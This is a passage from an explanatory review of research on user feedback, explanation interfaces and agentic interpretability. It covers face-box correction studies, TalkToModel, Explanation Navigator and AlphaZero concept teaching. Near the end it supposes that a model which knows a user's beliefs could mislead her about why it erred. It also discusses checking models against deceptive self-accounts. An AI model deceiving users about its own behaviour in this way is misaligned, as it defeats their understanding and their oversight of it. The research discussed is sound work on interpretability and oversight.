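*Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026) extends the experiment and gives weaker support for this. Its results come from 107 people, including some from the original study. Each person reviewed three rounds of 30 images in which a program had supposedly drawn boxes around human faces. The researchers prepared the boxes by hand so that the program appeared to be right 80% of the time in every round. Some participants only marked its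 answers as right or wrong, while others also corrected the boxes. The researchers told some people in each group that the program was learning from their feedback.

Honeycutt and colleagues say in their summary that people who corrected the boxes trusted the program less and thought it less accurate. Neither difference was statistically significant in their tests, though the one in perceived accuracy was borderline. People who corrected boxes did describe how the program had changed over time significantly more negatively. Across all groups, estimates of its accuracy fell between the first and third rounds. Telling people that the program was learning had no detectable effect on their answers.

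The researchers suggest that correcting a mistake takes time and so makes the mistake more memorable. They then ran two experiments with a program that sorted passages from textbooks into history and computer science. Some participants could change the list of words that the program treated as most relevant. This time, the type of feedback had no effect on trust or perceived accuracy. People in all groups thought the program had become more accurate, although it hadn't.

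Honeycutt and colleagues attribute the contrast to the kind of judgement involved. A box around a face is either right or wrong, so correcting it draws attention to an obvious error. Choosing relevant words is partly a matter of opinion, so it may feel more like teaching. This is plausible, but the experiments also differed in other ways, such as using text instead of images.

In both settings, people's impressions of the program changed while its accuracy stayed the same, so a user's feeling that her correction worked is weak evidence that it did.

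Giving feedback may help people understand a system even if it doesn't make them trust it. In *Improved Explanatory Efficacy on Human Affect and Workload through Interactive Process* (2019), people who could respond to a system's reasons were significantly more likely to agree correctly and confidently with those reasons. Repeated use without giving feedback didn't significantly improve understanding.

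### Asking questions in plain language

With charts and sliders, a user has to know which tool answers her question. TalkToModel, which Slack, Krishna and colleagues introduced in 2023, lets her type the question instead:

1. A language model translates the question into a command with a fixed grammar.
2. Software carries out the command on the classifier and its data.
3. The system puts the results into a written reply.

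For example, the email user might ask, "Why do Bob's messages go to sports?" A system of this kind would select Bob's messages and calculate which features contributed most to their scores. If she asked what would happen if Alice had sent them, it would change the sender and run the classifier again. The language model only has to interpret her questions. It doesn't have to guess which features affected the classifier's results, because the other software calculates that.

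In the developers' user study, 73% of healthcare workers agreed that they would use TalkToModel instead of a point-and-click system to understand a model that predicted disease, and 85% of machine-learning professionals found it easier to use. These figures measure preference and convenience, so they don't show whether anyone could correct a model more successfully.

A more natural conversation can even lead to worse decisions. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) compared a conversational assistant with a dashboard of explanations for people making loan decisions with advice from an AI system. People relied too much on the advice with both interfaces, accepting it when it was wrong. They over-relied on it more when the assistant used a large language model to make the conversation more natural. The researchers suspect that explanations made people think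 they understood the system better than they did.

### Reading too much into an explanation

People can also misunderstand an accurate explanation by using it to answer a question it doesn't address. Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, interviewed nine people without formal training in machine learning about a model that scored applications for a higher credit limit. They showed each person three explanations of one applicant's score:

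- A chart of contributions gave the amount by which each feature had raised or lowered the score.
- A counterfactual gave the smallest set of changes that would produce a better score.
- A set of curves showed how the score would change if one feature varied and the others stayed the same.

Participants generally understood what each explanation displayed, but when it didn't show enough to answer a question, they rarely said they couldn't tell. For example, all nine used the steepness or shape of the curves to judge which features mattered most to the applicant's score. Four used the contributions to judge whether raising a feature would raise or lower the score.

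A simple additive model shows why both inferences can fail. In such a model, a feature's contribution can be calculated as

contribution = weight × (applicant's value − average value)

Suppose the applicant's payment record is exactly average and has a weight of 5. Its curve is steep, but its contribution is zero. Suppose also that the number of loans is 3 above average and has a weight of −1, so its contribution is −3. Another loan would lower the score further, though someone might conclude from the −3 that the applicant needs more loans.

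Showing all three explanations together didn't reliably correct these mistakes. People tended to stay with the explanation they found most intuitive and took any apparent agreement with the others as confirmation. A conversational system that matched each question to a suitable explanation, as TalkToModel does, didn't solve the problem either. One participant read about the contributions and still preferred to judge importance from the curves, because they also showed the effects of changes. The system had answered the participant's new question without pointing out the earlier mistake.

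The Explanation Navigator adds that missing step by checking, before it answers, whether the explanation on the screen can support the conclusion the user wants to draw. If it can't, the system tells her why and shows her one that can. Suppose the email user is looking at the reasons for one message and asks whether the program always relies on Bob's name. A system designed this way would explain that the reasons apply only to that message, then show a summary of many messages.

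Xuan and colleagues tested the system online with 316 people, each of whom saw either contributions or curves. One group got only a short note about what the explanation showed. Another used a version of the assistant that pointed out the explanation's limits but offered no alternative. The third used the full Explanation Navigator. The two groups with an assistant had to ask it at least five questions about each of two applicants.

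Everyone then answered ten questions about two new applicants, without the assistant. For six of the questions, the correct answer was "cannot tell from this explanation".

| Test | Note only | Told the limits | Full Explanation Navigator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributions: questions the chart could answer | 67.6% | 79.2% | 80.4% |
| Contributions: questions it couldn't answer | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
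| Curves: questions they couldn't answer | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |

Choosing "cannot tell" more often doesn't fully explain the gains, since that alone would have reduced people's accuracy on the questions the chart could answer. Even with the full system, people missed more than a third of the questions that had no answer. The online study had no group that received a second explanation without hearing about the limits of the first, so the evidence that a second explanation alone isn't enough comes from the nine interviews.

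People's ratings were a poor guide to how much they had learned. The groups didn't differ significantly in how easy they found the explanations. Among those who saw contributions, people who had learned about the chart's limits understood it better than people who had read only the note, but rated it less detailed. A developer who relied on satisfaction ratings might therefore have chosen the less useful version.

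The test measured how well people understood an explanation. Nobody tried to correct the credit model, so the results don't show whether better understanding would have led to better corrections.

### A model that teaches its user

*Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes "agentic interpretability", in which a language model infers what a person knows and uses this to help her understand the model over several turns of conversation. If the email user seemed to believe that the program understood topics, it might tell her, without being asked, that it uses only words and senders, and then offer her a message to test this on.

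Kim and colleagues compare the model to a teacher who judges success by how much the student understands. A model that has no information about the person has to guess what she needs or explain everything at length. Kim and colleagues also argue that people need to keep improving their understanding of models as the models become more capable, and that a model could teach people ideas no human has discovered.

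An experiment with chess players offers some evidence that such teaching is possible. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) studied AlphaZero, a program that had learned chess by playing against itself. They searched its activations for directions that represented concepts, then kept the concepts that were new compared with human games and could be learned by another network from examples.

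Four grandmasters first tried to find the best moves in positions that illustrated these concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's moves in such positions and tried to solve new positions. All four improved. With so few players, some of the improvement could have come from practice with this kind of puzzle.

The grandmasters learned from examples, without a conversation. Kim and colleagues imagine a version that could talk to a player, find out which ideas she already knows and design puzzles just beyond her ability. The experiment measured whether people could learn from the model. It didn't involve correcting AlphaZero, which was already the stronger player.

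Kim and colleagues acknowledge that language models often can't explain why they do well or badly. They compare this to native speakers who can't state the grammatical rules they follow. They suggest that the person and the model investigate together, with the person proposing hypothetical cases and the model responding to them.

The approach is also hard to evaluate. A person's replies determine what the model explains next, so researchers can't easily repeat a conversation or change one part of it while holding the rest constant. People also differ in what they know and how they prefer to learn. Kim and colleagues suggest using language models in place of people during development, but accept that the final tests need real people.

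One proposal is to judge the conversation by what the person can do afterwards. If the aim is to learn about the model, the person should predict its behaviour on new cases. If the aim is to improve it, researchers should compare the changed model with the original on the behaviour the person wanted to change, while limiting other differences between them. For example, someone whose email program misfiles Bob's work messages could predict where it will put his next ten messages. After correcting the program, she could count how many of his work messages reach the right folder and how many other messages have moved.

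These tests matter because a model with information about a person's beliefs could also use it to mislead her. It might attribute a mistake to a message's wording, because she would find that convincing, when Bob's name was the real cause. Even without deception, a model's information about its user may affect its behaviour in subtle, unwanted ways. Kim and colleagues concede that their approach may be unsuitable for a deceptive model, and that conversation can miss important behaviour. They think methods that examine a model's internals directly may be more suitable for high-stakes safety work.

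Kim and colleagues also suggest combining the two approaches in what they call "open-model surgery", a direction for research that they haven't tested. Researchers would switch off connections or amplify activations while asking the model to explain how its behaviour changed, much as surgeons talk to patients during some brain operations. A model that gave a false account would have to keep it consistent with changes the researchers could measure.
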